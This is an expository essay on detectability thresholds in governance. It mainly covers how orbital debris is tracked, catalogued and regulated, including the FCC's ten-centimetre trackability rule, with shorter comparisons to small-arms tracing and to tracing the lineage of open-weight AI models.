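# Detectability thresholds in the governance of orbital debris, small arms and open-weight AI models

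## What it means for a governed object to be detectable

States license cars, register aircraft and tag cattle. Each scheme depends on officials being able to find an object, tell it apart from similar ones and trace it to someone who can answer for it. A *detectability threshold* is the size, condition or state of the records below which a regulator, with the means available, can no longer reliably do all three. Orbital debris, small arms and open-weight AI models are very different, but many of them fall below this threshold.

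Space debris is every artificial object in Earth orbit that no longer works, from dead satellites and spent rocket stages down to tiny fragments. The rules on it are mostly voluntary. In 2002 the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, a forum of national space agencies, published guidelines advising operators to release as little debris as possible, avoid explosions, clear crowded orbits once a mission ends and prevent collisions. Each state decides whether and how to write these into national law. The European Space Agency reports every year on how far operators comply (ESA, 2026). It relies largely on catalogues, which list orbiting objects that are observed by radar and telescope often enough for their paths to be predicted. Under a treaty called the Liability Convention, a state can claim compensation for damage caused by another state's space object.

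Small arms are weapons for one person to carry and use, such as pistols and rifles. The main global agreement on tracing them is the United Nations' International Tracing Instrument (2005). Under it, states agree to make manufacturers put a unique mark on every weapon, to keep records of the marked weapons, and to answer one another's trace requests. The agreement was a compromise. As the Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) points out, it binds states politically but not legally, and it leaves out ammunition.

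An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and change it. A changed version is called a *derivative*. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantisation stores the numbers less precisely to save space. People publish many of their derivatives on Hugging Face, a platform whose model pages have a field for naming the parent model. Regulation of open-weight models is newer and less settled than regulation of orbital debris or small arms, and consists of licence terms, the platform's own conventions and some new statutes aimed at developers. Weights have no equivalent of a serial number unless a developer embeds one.

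### Detection, identification and attribution

Tracing an object takes three steps. *Detection* is noticing that the object exists, *identification* is establishing which object it is, and *attribution* is establishing who is responsible for it. Tracing can fail at different steps for different objects, although people don't usually distinguish the steps in everyday speech.

Analysts may be unable to tell which launch a fragment came from even after US Space Force radars have tracked it for months. They have detected the fragment, and they have identified it in the limited sense that they can predict where it will be tomorrow and recognise it when it reappears. But without a launch, they have no state to hold responsible. McDowell's *GCAT*, a public catalogue of artificial space objects, lists several hundred such pieces, "real well-tracked objects" that would be in the main US catalogue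 if anyone could link them to a known launch.

Police can have a pistol in an evidence room and still be unable to trace it. If it has no serial number, officers cannot distinguish it in sales records from other pistols of the same pattern. ATF, the US federal firearms agency, starts a trace with the weapon's markings, uses them to identify the manufacturer or importer, and then follows the gun through wholesaler and retailer to the last known retail buyer. Without a serial number, police cannot find the owner this way, though a witness or a fingerprint on the grip may still lead to them.

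A model is harder to trace when its uploader left the parent field blank. Anyone can download the file and compute a checksum that distinguishes it from every other file on the platform. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the questions that matter as "What model is this?" and what modifications it has undergone since its release, and a checksum is nearly useless for answering either. Attribution is also incomplete, because the account name identifies only the uploader, who is usually not the company that trained the parent model.

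The steps need not happen in order, either. ESA counts an object as "asserted" when no surveillance system has reported it but engineers know from the mission design that it was there, as with a rocket stage that falls back into the atmosphere soon after releasing its satellite. Such an object is attributed without ever being detected. When a satellite breaks up in a known event, analysts can attribute the whole cloud of pieces to one owner without being able to tell which part of the satellite any piece came from.

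Separating detection from identification and attribution also explains why some claims only seem to conflict. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* (2026) describes objects smaller than about 10 cm as "largely undetectable", while NASA's *Radar Measurements* describes a radar that supplies data on debris down to about 5 mm. NASA uses these data to estimate how many small pieces there are, but nobody tracks and recognizes each one. The detection threshold for debris therefore lies well below the identification threshold. *New Avenues of Space Sustainability* is describing a failure of identification and attribution, because after a collision investigators rarely have the databases to establish which object did the damage or which state is responsible for it. Larger objects can also go unidentified. *Streak detection in the VST/OmegaCAM archive using deep learning* (2026) compared the trails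 that orbiting objects left in a telescope's images with the public catalogue, and at least a fifth of the real trails matched nothing in it.

### What a detection limit is

Detection is a statistical matter, and the standard account of it comes from chemistry. In 1968 Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), asked what his colleagues meant by the "detection limit" of a measurement. NIST's retrospective *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how he applied eight published definitions to one simple task, counting a weak radioactive source for ten minutes. The resulting detection limits differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

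Part of the trouble was that one term covered two quantities. When an instrument measures a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance being tested for, the reading is rarely exactly zero. Repeated blank readings scatter around a background value, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how widely. To tell a real signal from this scatter, an analyst has to draw a line and decide how often a blank may cross it by chance. If the analyst accepts 5% of the time, and the readings follow the normal bell curve, the line belongs 1.645σ above the background, because 5% of the curve lies beyond that point. Currie called this line the *critical level*. A reading above it counts as a detection.

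It is tempting to stop there and say that the instrument can detect anything larger than 1.645σ. It can't, at least not reliably. A sample whose true signal is exactly 1.645σ will give readings scattered around that value, half of them above the line and half below, so the analyst will miss it half the time. To miss a real signal only 5% of the time, the true signal has to sit a further 1.645σ above the line. That higher value is the *detection limit*:

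critical level = 1.645σ

detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The critical level is used to judge a measurement already made, while the detection limit describes in advance what the method can reliably find. Physicists who look for traces of radioactive contamination still use both, as in *Ultra-trace analysis of U and Th in organic liquid scintillators* (2025).

The detection limit is 3.29σ only if σ is known and the noise is as large when a signal is present as when it is absent. Currie (1995), in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods including detection and quantification capabilities*, prepared for the international chemists' union, warned against treating the limit as a fixed multiple of σ. If the analyst has to measure a fresh blank beside each sample, the scatter of the two readings combines, and the critical level and detection limit rise to 2.33σ and 4.65σ. If σ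 is estimated from only five blank readings, the multiplier for the critical level is 2.132 instead of 1.645. Currie also insisted that a result below the critical level does not show that the substance is absent, only that the method did not detect it on that occasion.

σ depends on the instrument and its surroundings, but the 5% error rate is a choice. Currie offered it as a default and said that circumstances might call for tighter control of one error or the other. Lowering the tolerated rate of false alarms to 0.1%, while keeping the rate of misses at 5%, raises the critical level to 3.09σ and the detection limit to about 4.7σ. The smallest signal that the same instrument can reliably detect is then over 40% larger.

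How strict a test should be depends on how many objects a regulator tests and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Screening 100,000 innocent objects produces about 5,000 false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 100 at 0.1%. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) considered a false accusation the worst mistake that *modelDNA*, their tool for comparing a model's weights with those of possible parents, could make. The tool therefore names a parent only when the estimated probability reaches 0.90, and reports "suggestive, not conclusive" between 0.50 and 0.90. Its developers accepted that it would miss some real descendants. An airport screener has reason to accept more false alarms, since searching an innocent passenger takes a few minutes and missing a gun may get people killed.

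Detection in space surveillance also depends on both physics and choice. *Detection of small radar cross-section orbital debris with the Haystack radar* (2005) reports that the probability of detecting a small target falls gradually towards zero as its echo nears the radar's noise. Any single cut-off size is therefore a choice. Analysts then apply a stricter test before cataloguing an object. A former orbital analyst recalled in The Space Review giving provisional numbers to objects that might not be large or stable enough for regular tracking, and cataloguing them only if they were tracked.

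Currie's scheme only partly applies to guns and models. A detection limit needs a known or assumed distribution of blanks. For model fingerprinting, the equivalent of a blank is a pair of unrelated models, and unrelated models can resemble each other quite a lot, so the background has to be measured. A stamped serial number is barely a noisy signal. People can also work against the test, which noise does not do, by filing off a serial number or altering a model to disguise its parent. An error rate measured on ordinary objects is therefore a poor guide to how the test will perform on objects that somebody has deliberately changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that people can get round methods for tracing models with some effort, but argues that the methods are still worth having, as fingerprints are in criminal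 investigations.

### Where thresholds come from

A debris fragment carries no readable mark, and whether anyone finds it depends mainly on the sensitivity of the radar or telescope. A better sensor lowers the detection threshold without any change to the object, but it does not improve attribution to the same degree. ESA observes that better sensors have made it possible to track smaller debris reliably, and that people now know of a good deal of debris without knowing all the events that produced it. Better detection can therefore increase the number of known objects that have no known owner.

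The detectability threshold for guns comes from their design, so better sensors don't help if the maker never marked the gun. The United Nations instrument calls for durable marks on an exposed surface that can be read without tools. It recommends marking a part whose destruction would permanently disable the weapon, such as the frame or receiver, which holds the working parts.

Records are a third limit on detectability, because they can be missing or wrong even when the object itself is unchanged. States under the instrument undertake to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20. A trace of an older rifle may therefore fail because the records are gone, even if the serial number is still legible. Models depend on records even more, because most carry no deliberate mark. Naming the parent model on a model-sharing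 platform is optional, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) adds that no mechanism exists to check whether the answer is correct. Fewer than a third of the models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) name a parent. A wrong record may be worse than a missing one, because it can implicate the wrong party. *Spanner* (2026) compared 101 parent labels on Hugging Face with the models' weights and found two that did not fit, though it does not say outright that those labels are false.

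It also matters whether an object was ever traceable. US law did not require a serial number on a gun that someone made at home for personal use, and ATF (2022) reported that police struggle to determine who made such a gun, where or when, and to whom it later passed. Laboratories cannot restore a number to a gun that never had one, but they may recover one that was ground off a factory pistol, and a record of that number probably still exists. ATF runs a programme that uses forensic methods on such pistols. Durable marks help with guns that lose their traceability, but guns that never had any need a rule that applies to their makers, or an official to mark them once found. The United Nations instrument has states mark and record the illicit weapons they find, or destroy them.

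Debris and models complicate this distinction. A pistol remains the same pistol after someone grinds off its serial number, but when a catalogued satellite breaks up, each fragment is a new, uncatalogued object. A model derived from another is likewise a new model, even if its parent was thoroughly documented. Traceability has to be established again each time, and it can be lost with every further round of fine-tuning or merging.

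### Legal thresholds

A detectability threshold differs from a legal threshold, which is the line above or below which a rule applies. Legislators draw legal lines for many reasons, which need not include what a regulator can find. For example, the United Nations small arms instrument excludes antique weapons and mortars of 100 mm calibre or more, although large mortars are hardly more difficult to find than pistols.

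A legal threshold can also be useful when it lies below the detectability threshold. Since 2023, ESA's standard has required that a spacecraft in low Earth orbit (up to 2,000 km) keep its total probability of colliding with objects larger than 1 cm below one in a thousand between the end of its mission and re-entry. Most objects near that size are in no catalogue, but the rule works because an engineer can calculate the probability from an estimate of the whole population, without identifying individual pieces. Rules that require knowledge of the individual object are more likely to fail. Some AI rules take effect above a certain quantity of training compute, but a weights file doesn't record that quantity, so a regulator holding a model of unknown origin must estimate whether it exceeds the threshold.

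Currie illustrated this relation with a diagram of an imaginary earthquake warning system. Society sets the smallest earthquake that the system must not miss. The instruments can detect a release of a warning chemical, such as radon, only above a certain size. The system is adequate only if the smallest detectable release corresponds to an earthquake no larger than the one society has set.

Lawmakers sometimes avoid the problem by making undetectability itself the offence. Under the United Nations instrument, a weapon without the required marks is illicit for that reason alone, whoever holds it. The U.S. *Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988* went further and defined undetectability by reference to a detector. It banned new firearms that, without grips, stocks and magazines, are harder for a walk-through metal detector to pick up than a "Security Exemplar", a handgun-shaped object made from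 3.7 ounces (about 105 grams) of stainless steel. Congress also told the government to reduce that weight as detectors improved, so a gun that 1988 detectors could not find could become legal once better detectors could find it.

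## How orbital debris is tracked, and where tracking stops

The US military runs the Space Surveillance Network, a set of radars and telescopes around the world, and publishes the main catalogue of objects in orbit. Most debris never gets a complete entry. On 30 April 2025 the International Space Station climbed about half a kilometre to avoid a piece that has one, catalogue number 35272. Its international designator, 2005-024L, ties it to the 24th launch of 2005. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), it appears to come from the Chinese rocket stage that put the SJ-7 satellite into orbit that year. Controllers therefore knew where the piece was going and, fairly confidently, whose it was.

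### From an echo to a catalogue entry

Tracking starts when a sensor detects an object. A radar transmits pulses and uses the echoes to measure the object's distance, its direction and how fast it is approaching or receding. A telescope records reflected sunlight, which gives the object's direction but not its distance. Some sensors point to where a known object should appear, while others search without a cue and can detect pieces that nobody knew about.

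In principle, an object's position and velocity at one moment are enough to determine its orbit. In practice the first estimate is crude, because a piece in low orbit crosses a radar's view in minutes. If the radar overestimates the speed of a piece 500 km up by one metre per second, out of about 7,600, the calculated orbit is slightly too large and takes too long to complete. The predicted position then falls about 17 km further behind the real one on every revolution. After a day the prediction is off by about 260 km, and a narrow beam pointed there will miss the piece.

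Analysts therefore need more sightings, and they have to work out which ones belong to the same object. Software compares each new detection with the predicted positions of everything already catalogued. Analysts then search the unmatched detections for several that fit a single orbit. This doesn't always work. ESA leaves a group of objects out of its statistics, including some that move too unpredictably for anyone to link the observations. Thin sheets of insulation are a typical case, because the push of sunlight on them changes as they tumble.

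Recorded orbits also become outdated. Air drag lowers objects in low orbit by an amount that varies with solar activity, so sensors have to find each object repeatedly. According to a presentation published by UNOOSA, the United Nations space office, US Space Command updates its catalogue daily. Many studies assume that observing an object once every 24 hours is enough to keep track of it, but *Cataloguing performance assessment method of SST sensor networks* argues that nobody has properly justified this figure. It proposes using each network's coverage to calculate which objects the network can keep track of and how accurate their recorded orbits will be.

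The last step is to find out where the object came from. GCAT's *Analyst Objects* lists the traditional conditions for adding newly found debris to the main US catalogue. The piece must have stayed in orbit for more than one revolution, and analysts must have followed a well-determined orbit over many revolutions and tied the piece to a specific launch. Until then it may hold only a provisional "analyst" number, and analysts have reused some of these numbers for several objects in entirely different orbits.

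McDowell has tried to match the provisional objects whose orbits are public to their launches, with varying success. Debris from a 1965 launch called SNAPSHOT has such a distinctive orbit that he could assign it with fairly high confidence. Another cloud comes mostly from three American Delta rocket stages that exploded in 1973, 1975 and 1977. Each piece almost certainly came from one of the three, but he can't tell which. Sun-synchronous orbits, which Earth-observation satellites favour because they pass over each place at the same local time, have too many candidate launches for him to draw up a shortlist, so he labels those pieces "Unknown SSO debris".

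Even working satellites can go unidentified for a while. Many small satellites now share a rocket, and trackers have to match each object in a cluster of similar ones to an operator. ESA measures how long this takes for every shared launch since 2018, but stops counting at twelve months because trackers may never identify some of the satellites. Until trackers identify a satellite, nobody can effectively coordinate an avoidance manoeuvre with its owner.

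### Why size matters so much

The strength of an echo depends on the object's *radar cross-section*, roughly the area it presents to the radar. For an object larger than the radar's wavelength, this is close to its physical area, so halving the diameter cuts the echo to a quarter. An object much smaller than the wavelength barely disturbs the wave. For a metal sphere of diameter *d* and a radar of wavelength λ, the formula is then

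cross-section ≈ (9π⁵/4) × *d*⁶ / λ⁴

For objects up to about a fifth of the radar's wavelength in diameter, echo strength scales with the sixth power of the diameter, so halving the diameter cuts the echo 64-fold.

The echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the object and the echo spreads out again on its way back. If halving a sphere's diameter makes its echo 64 times weaker, the smaller sphere must be about 2.8 times closer (the fourth root of 64) to return the same signal.

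The large tracking radars the United States built during the Cold War used a wavelength of about 70 cm. If a radar at that wavelength can just detect a 10 cm sphere at 2,000 km, it can detect a 5 cm sphere only out to about 700 km, and a 2.5 cm sphere out to 250 km, which is lower than nearly all satellites fly. A 1 cm sphere returns a millionth of the echo of a 10 cm sphere at the same distance, so the radar could detect it only within 63 km, too low for it to stay in orbit. The usual limit of about 10 cm in low orbit is therefore not a sharp threshold but a round number for the range of sizes over which the echo weakens steeply at the wavelengths, powers and distances of the older network.

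Designers can partly overcome this limit by using a shorter wavelength. Space Fence, the newest of the big US search radars, works at a wavelength of roughly 10 cm. Because the formula divides by λ⁴, a 1 cm sphere has a cross-section about 2,400 times larger at 10 cm than at 70 cm. eoPortal's *Space Fence* likewise attributes the radar's ability to detect much smaller debris than earlier systems to its higher frequency.

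Geostationary satellites orbit some 36,000 km up. A radar echo from there is about 1.7 million times weaker than one from the same object at 1,000 km. Trackers therefore rely heavily on telescopes, which lose less signal with distance because the Sun lights the object and the light weakens only on its way from the object to the telescope. Even so, a 10 cm piece reflects a hundredth as much light as a 1 m piece with the same surface. The National Research Council's *Limiting Future Collision Risk to Spacecraft* (2011) put the threshold for the US catalogue at about 1 m in geostationary orbit, compared with 10 cm in low orbit.

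All these sizes are estimates. A radar measures an echo, and NASA uses a formula to convert the echo into a diameter. The formula is based on a ground experiment of the early 1990s, in which the US military fired a 150 g projectile at a 35 kg satellite at 6 km/s and researchers measured the cross-sections of the fragments. It works less well for other kinds of debris. When NASA's radars found droplets of metal coolant that had leaked from Russian radar satellites, the formula gave a total mass of 60 kg. Treating the droplets as metal spheres, which they were, gave 150 kg. Because mass is proportional to the cube of diameter, that discrepancy corresponds to an error of about a third in the typical diameter. The National Research Council considered the lack of calibration for modern materials a significant source of uncertainty.

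### What the newer radars can keep track of

The Space Fence radar on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific became operational in March 2020. Lockheed Martin, which built it, advertised it in *Space Fence Now Actively Monitors Orbital Debris as Small as a Marble*. *FY20 Air Force Programs*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), is more guarded. It reports, based on limited testing, that the radar tracks objects roughly the size of a cherry in low orbit, and that it has added many new objects to the catalogue. But it also reports that one site does not have enough power to detect and follow all of these small objects continuously. DOT&E's *FY19 Air Force Programs* had also cited the single site's limited coverage. The Air Force had planned a second site in Australia, but it had no funding.

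A marble and a cherry are about the same size, so the two accounts differ mainly over what "monitors" means. A radar can track a piece once by holding it in its beam for one pass, but the network has to find the piece repeatedly over months to catalogue it. A piece that only one radar can detect has far fewer chances to be found again than one the whole network can follow.

Before Space Fence opened, IDA, a research institute that worked on how to test the radar, repeated a forecast that the number of routinely tracked objects would rise from about 17,000 to more than 100,000. The current total is less than half the forecast, and about 19,600 of the objects in it are satellites. Some of the missing objects may be on the provisional list, which held 17,600 objects in February 2022 according to GCAT. NASA's newsletter reports that Space Fence has lowered the old 10 cm limit in low orbit, but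 doesn't give the new one.

LeoLabs, an American company that sells tracking data, built radars in the same frequency band as Space Fence and designed them to detect debris down to about 2 cm. The contribution of commercial and other independent networks is easiest to judge from individual break-ups. In January 2025 a satellite of nearly four tonnes broke up in medium Earth orbit, between low and geostationary orbit. ESA records 67 fragments from reports outside the US network, while the US catalogue lists none. For a December break-up in low orbit, ESA records ten fragments from such reports and the US catalogue again lists none. ESA warns that such counts are hard to compare because the networks' detection limits vary.

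NASA's research radars detect much smaller debris, which they count but do not track. According to the National Research Council, they point at a fixed patch of sky and can detect debris as small as 6 mm with the Haystack radar in Massachusetts and 2 mm with Goldstone in California. Radars that far north cannot observe debris whose orbits stay close to the equator. NASA still relies on these radars, and its *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) covers their measurements for 2024 and 2025.

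The gap between the smallest debris that can be detected and the smallest that is catalogued is even wider around geostationary orbit. Pultarova (2026), in *Space junk debris cloud discovered in high-traffic orbit 'is a potential minefield'*, reports on a study that found debris of about 5 cm there. The cataloguing threshold at that altitude is 1 m, and a 5 cm piece reflects around 400 times less light than a 1 m piece.

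### The catalogue against the estimated population

In figures updated on 2 November 2026, ESA (2026) puts the number of objects that surveillance networks regularly track and keep in their catalogues at about 47,360. For everything else it relies on a statistical model of the debris population, which gives these estimates for February 2026:

| Size | Estimated number in orbit |
|---|---|
| Larger than 10 cm | 68,450 |
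| 1 cm to 10 cm | 1.5 million |
| 1 mm to 1 cm | 230 million |

The first two rows total about 1.57 million objects larger than 1 cm. The catalogue holds about 3% as many, or about 0.02% if the total includes millimetre-sized pieces.

Trackers probably hold less than 69% of the objects larger than 10 cm, the share given by dividing the 47,360 catalogued objects by the model's estimate of 68,450. The catalogue includes some smaller pieces in low orbit and misses many pieces between 10 cm and 1 m near geostationary orbit. The two figures also have different dates. The model includes about 11,300 active satellites, whereas ESA's November count includes about 15,800 working ones. Launches between February and November explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because operators launched only about 4,400 satellites in all of 2025 and more than a thousand fell back to Earth.

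Even the number of catalogued objects depends on the catalogue used. *Satellite statistics* (McDowell, 2026) lists 34,641 catalogued objects in orbit on 17 September, nearly 13,000 fewer than ESA. ESA merges the American data with other sources, including a Russian catalogue, and much of the difference is probably objects that no one has tied to a launch.

### Objects with no known launch

ESA puts an object in the "unidentified" class when nobody can trace it to a launch and establish what it is. By the end of 2025 the class had 11,087 members, a quarter of the 44,964 objects that ESA counted. They are very unevenly spread:

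| Orbit | Objects | Unidentified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | 25,060 | 45 | 0.2% |
| Geostationary and nearby | 6,319 | 3,633 | 57% |
| Elongated, crossing from medium to geostationary altitude | 5,555 | 2,555 | 46% |
| Highly elongated, reaching beyond geostationary altitude | 2,350 | 1,960 | 83% |
| All others | 5,680 | 2,894 | 51% |

The figure of 45 for low orbit is small at least partly because the United States traditionally keeps debris out of its main catalogue until analysts have identified the launch it came from. Unidentified pieces in low orbit therefore tend to stay on the provisional list, where ESA's count mostly misses them. There are exceptions. Phillips, in *A possible technique for giving names to nameless satellites*, notes that some catalogued objects on the US military's public website belong to no known launch. For high orbits, ESA can also draw on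 the Russian data, and unidentified objects there are much more likely to appear in its totals.

The class of unidentified objects is growing quickly. Of the 8,488 objects that ESA added in 2025, 3,509 were unidentified, and only one of these was in low orbit. Unidentified objects made up 86% of the additions that were not satellites. Part of the growth comes from better sensors, which detect old pieces that analysts can rarely trace to an event.

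ESA suspects that many of the unidentified objects that appeared in 2024 come from break-ups near geostationary orbit, and expects that further work could link them to known events. In 2025, however, the number of unidentified objects kept growing even though new break-ups added few fragments to the catalogue. ESA has flagged the mismatch between detected and catalogued fragments for future attention.

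## Managing debris that is too small to track

The catalogues hold only about 3% of the estimated debris larger than 1 cm, so nobody can warn satellite operators to steer around the rest. Instead, space agencies estimate how many pieces there are, engineers build satellites to survive the smallest, and regulators use licences to control what operators launch and what they leave in orbit.

### Estimating how much debris there is

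Most estimates of this debris come from two computer models, NASA's ORDEM (Orbital Debris Engineering Model) and ESA's MASTER (Meteoroid and Space Debris Terrestrial Environment Reference). An engineer enters a satellite's orbit and a date, and the model gives the *flux*, the number of pieces above a chosen size expected to strike each square metre in a year.

NASA builds ORDEM mainly from measurements, with a different method for each range of sizes. It uses the catalogue for pieces larger than about 10 cm, and its research radars for those between a few millimetres and 10 cm. Analysts calculate the flux at each altitude from the number of pieces that crossed the beam, the width of the beam and how long the radar observed. They then scale up, assuming that these pieces are typical of others in similar orbits. The sampling error is about 10% for a count of 100 pieces and about 50% for a count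 of four.

For still smaller debris, NASA examined surfaces returned from orbit, chiefly the windows and radiators of the Space Shuttles. Technicians measured the craters and analysed the residue in them to tell paint and metal from natural meteoroids. The number of craters, divided by the exposed area and the time in orbit, gave the flux. But the Shuttle last flew in 2011 and never went much higher than 600 km. Many Earth-observation satellites fly between 700 and 900 km, so estimates of millimetre-sized debris at those altitudes depend on extrapolation.

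ESA builds its debris model, MASTER, by simulating the fragments from each known explosion and collision and calculating how air drag, sunlight and gravity would have moved them since. ESA then adds other sources, such as slag from solid-fuel rocket motors, and checks the result against radar samples and surfaces returned from orbit.

Simulating the fragments requires a rule for how things break. NASA's standard break-up model, which draws on ground tests and observed break-ups, gives the number of fragments larger than *L* metres from a collision that destroys both objects as

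number of fragments = 0.1 × *M*^0.75 × *L*^−1.71

where *M* is the combined mass in kilograms. If the two objects weigh a tonne between them, the formula gives about 900 fragments larger than 10 cm, 47,000 larger than 1 cm and 2.4 million larger than 1 mm. Analysts who have catalogued the 900 can therefore estimate the rest, provided that the objects broke up in the way the formula assumes.

ORDEM and MASTER agree fairly well on large debris, where both draw on catalogues, but their estimates for millimetre-sized debris can differ severalfold. The difference matters to regulators because American licensing rules set limits that applicants can check with NASA software, which takes its flux from ORDEM.

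### From flux to the chance of a hit

The flux leads directly to the risk for a particular satellite:

expected hits = flux × area × time

probability of at least one hit = 1 − exp(−expected hits)

At an illustrative flux of 0.00001 hits per square metre per year, a satellite with an area of 10 square metres would be hit an average of 0.00001 × 10 × 5 = 0.0005 times in five years, which is a 0.05% chance of being hit. An operator with one satellite might reasonably ignore that risk, but an operator with 5,000 such satellites would expect 2.5 hits over the same period, with a 92% chance of at least one.

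The illustrative flux is probably too low for debris larger than 1 cm. A square metre moving at 10 km/s relative to the debris, a typical speed in low orbit, sweeps out about 316 cubic kilometres in a year. A flux of 0.00001 pieces per square metre per year therefore implies one piece per 32 million cubic kilometres, or about 40,000 pieces spread evenly through low Earth orbit. ESA's model estimates that there are 1.57 million pieces larger than 1 cm across all orbits. If only a quarter of them were in low orbit, the average flux would be about ten times the illustrative one. The single satellite would then have a 0.5% chance of being hit in five years, and the fleet would take about 25 hits on average.

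Even that average covers large differences between altitudes. Debris is densest at around 800 km, where the air is too thin to bring it down quickly, and much sparser below 500 km. The probability formula also assumes that hits are independent, which is wrong just after a break-up, when fragments travel together and a satellite may cross the cloud several times in a day.

### What a shield can stop

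An aluminium sphere 1 cm across weighs 1.4 grams. At 10 km/s it carries about 71 kilojoules, as much energy as a one-tonne car travelling at 43 km/h.

Engineers protect spacecraft against debris this small with a design that the astronomer Fred Whipple proposed in the 1940s. They mount a thin sheet a few centimetres in front of the spacecraft's wall. When a particle hits the sheet, it shatters and partly melts, and the resulting cloud spreads out in the gap and strikes the wall over a much larger area. A sheet and a wall together can stop a particle that would go through a single wall of the same total weight. On the International Space Station, engineers put layers of ceramic cloth and Kevlar in the gap, and the best of these shields stop an aluminium sphere about 1 cm across.

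The Space Station is exposed to debris roughly 1 cm to 10 cm across, which is too large for its shields to stop and too small to track, although newer radars are lowering the upper limit. Most satellites have much thinner protection, and a piece of a few millimetres may disable one if it hits a fuel tank or a cable. Better shields can narrow this range only slowly, because a 2 cm piece has eight times the mass of a 1 cm piece, and so eight times the energy at the same speed, while every extra kilogram of shield adds to the launch cost. Engineers also can't put a metal sheet in front of a solar panel or a window.

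Pieces in this gap can break up a satellite completely, not just disable it. In NASA's break-up model, a collision is completely destructive if its energy exceeds 40 joules per gram of the target. For a 500 kg satellite that is 20 megajoules, the kinetic energy of a 400-gram object moving at 10 km/s. An aluminium sphere of that mass is 6.6 cm across. By the formula above, the collision would produce nearly 28,000 fragments larger than 1 cm.

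Operators may learn little about an object that hits their satellite. On 23 August 2016 ESA's Sentinel-1A, a radar satellite about 700 km up, suddenly lost a little power, and its orbit and orientation shifted slightly. Engineers switched on its onboard cameras and found a damaged area about 40 cm across on one solar panel. ESA first assumed the object was a few millimetres wide, but later calculations from the shift in the satellite's motion suggested about 1 cm. The satellite kept working. US trackers detected some fragments from it, but nobody identified the object that hit it.

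In November 2025, three Chinese astronauts were about to return from the Tiangong space station in their Shenzhou-20 capsule when they found cracks in one of its windows. China's space officials judged that debris was the most likely cause, and the capsule's designers estimated that the piece was less than 1 mm across. The crew came home on 14 November in the Shenzhou-21 capsule, which had just brought their replacements. This left the replacements with no safe way home until an uncrewed spacecraft reached the station on 25 November.

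### The Swarm satellites

Regulators cannot control fragments, so they regulate the people who launch satellites. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio transmitters, does much of this work. The FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020) explains that Congress allows the agency to license a transmitter only if doing so serves the public interest, and that debris threatens every satellite that uses radio. Operators also control their satellites by radio, so the FCC can use licences to influence how they fly them.

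The FCC used this power against Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up that wanted to relay short messages from remote sensors. In 2017 Swarm applied to test four satellites called SpaceBEEs, each about 10 cm by 10 cm by 2.8 cm. The FCC refused that December, saying that the US surveillance network could not reliably track objects so thin. Swarm had proposed that each satellite report its own GPS position and carry reflectors to strengthen its radar echo. The FCC answered that the GPS reports would stop when the satellite failed, and that the reflectors worked only at frequencies that few of the network's radars used.

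Swarm launched the satellites anyway, on an Indian rocket on 12 January 2018, and exchanged signals with them from ground stations in Georgia. In December 2018 it paid $900,000 to settle the case, and agreed to closer supervision and to notify the FCC before future launches.

The satellites turned out to be trackable. The US network catalogued them, and LeoLabs tracked them too. In 2019 the FCC licensed Swarm to operate 150 satellites of about the same size. The original refusal was still defensible, because the FCC had to decide before launch, when nobody had shown that the reflectors would work. If the satellites had proved untrackable, the FCC could not have retrieved them.

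### The ten-centimetre rule

In 2020 the FCC adopted a general rule that presumes a satellite in low Earth orbit is trackable if it measures at least 10 cm in its smallest dimension, not counting parts that unfold in space. The operator of a smaller satellite has to show that trackers can follow it, and the agency judges each case separately.

The FCC took the rule's definition of "trackable" from NASA. An object is trackable if surveillance systems, in regular operation, can keep following it so that it is "re-acquirable at will", and can measure its orbit well enough to warn of collisions. NASA added that this would typically mean several sensors could each detect the object routinely.

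The satellite company Swarm objected that size should be only one of several factors, and an association of small-satellite companies wanted applicants only to certify that widely available technology could track their satellites. Both pointed out that tracking would improve. The FCC replied that the case-by-case route already left room for smaller satellites, but that their operators should pay to make them as trackable as larger ones, perhaps by hiring a commercial tracking company. Global NewSpace Operators asked how accurate and how frequent the tracking had to be. The FCC declined to say, because the answer would depend on the method, but it expected applicants to show that their method had worked before.

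The rule's critics are right that a company designing a 5 cm satellite cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough. But the FCC would have had to revise a fixed standard of accuracy whenever sensors improved. The presumption gives most applicants a quick answer and requires difficult judgement in only a small number of cases.

Keplerian Tech wanted the FCC to require every satellite to carry an independent tracking beacon like the one the company had developed. NASA warned against relying on devices that stop working when the satellite loses power, and noted that too few surveillance systems could use beacons or reflectors. A dead satellite cannot move to avoid a collision, so it has to be trackable without these aids.

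A faster licensing procedure for systems of up to ten small satellites is less flexible. *Applications for streamlined small space station authorization*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires every satellite to measure at least 10 cm in its smallest dimension, regardless of its tracking arrangements. This requirement was still in the code in August 2026.

### What the 2026 rules keep

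In July 2026 the FCC adopted *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), which completely replaces its satellite rules and leaves the effective date to a later notice. The main purpose was faster licensing, but the new rules keep the ten-centimetre presumption as part of a stronger obligation. Previously an applicant had to describe how trackers would follow its satellites. Under the new rules every satellite in Earth orbit "must be trackable", unless the FCC licensed it before they take effect.

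The new rules also cover higher orbits, where a 10 cm satellite is much harder to see. On NASA's advice, the FCC lets applicants certify that satellites operating above 2,000 km are at least 1 m in their smallest dimension. Applicants who cannot certify this do not need a waiver, but must supply more information about tracking. The FCC has proposed adding the 1 m figure to the operating rules, which currently contain a presumption only for satellites in or crossing low orbit.

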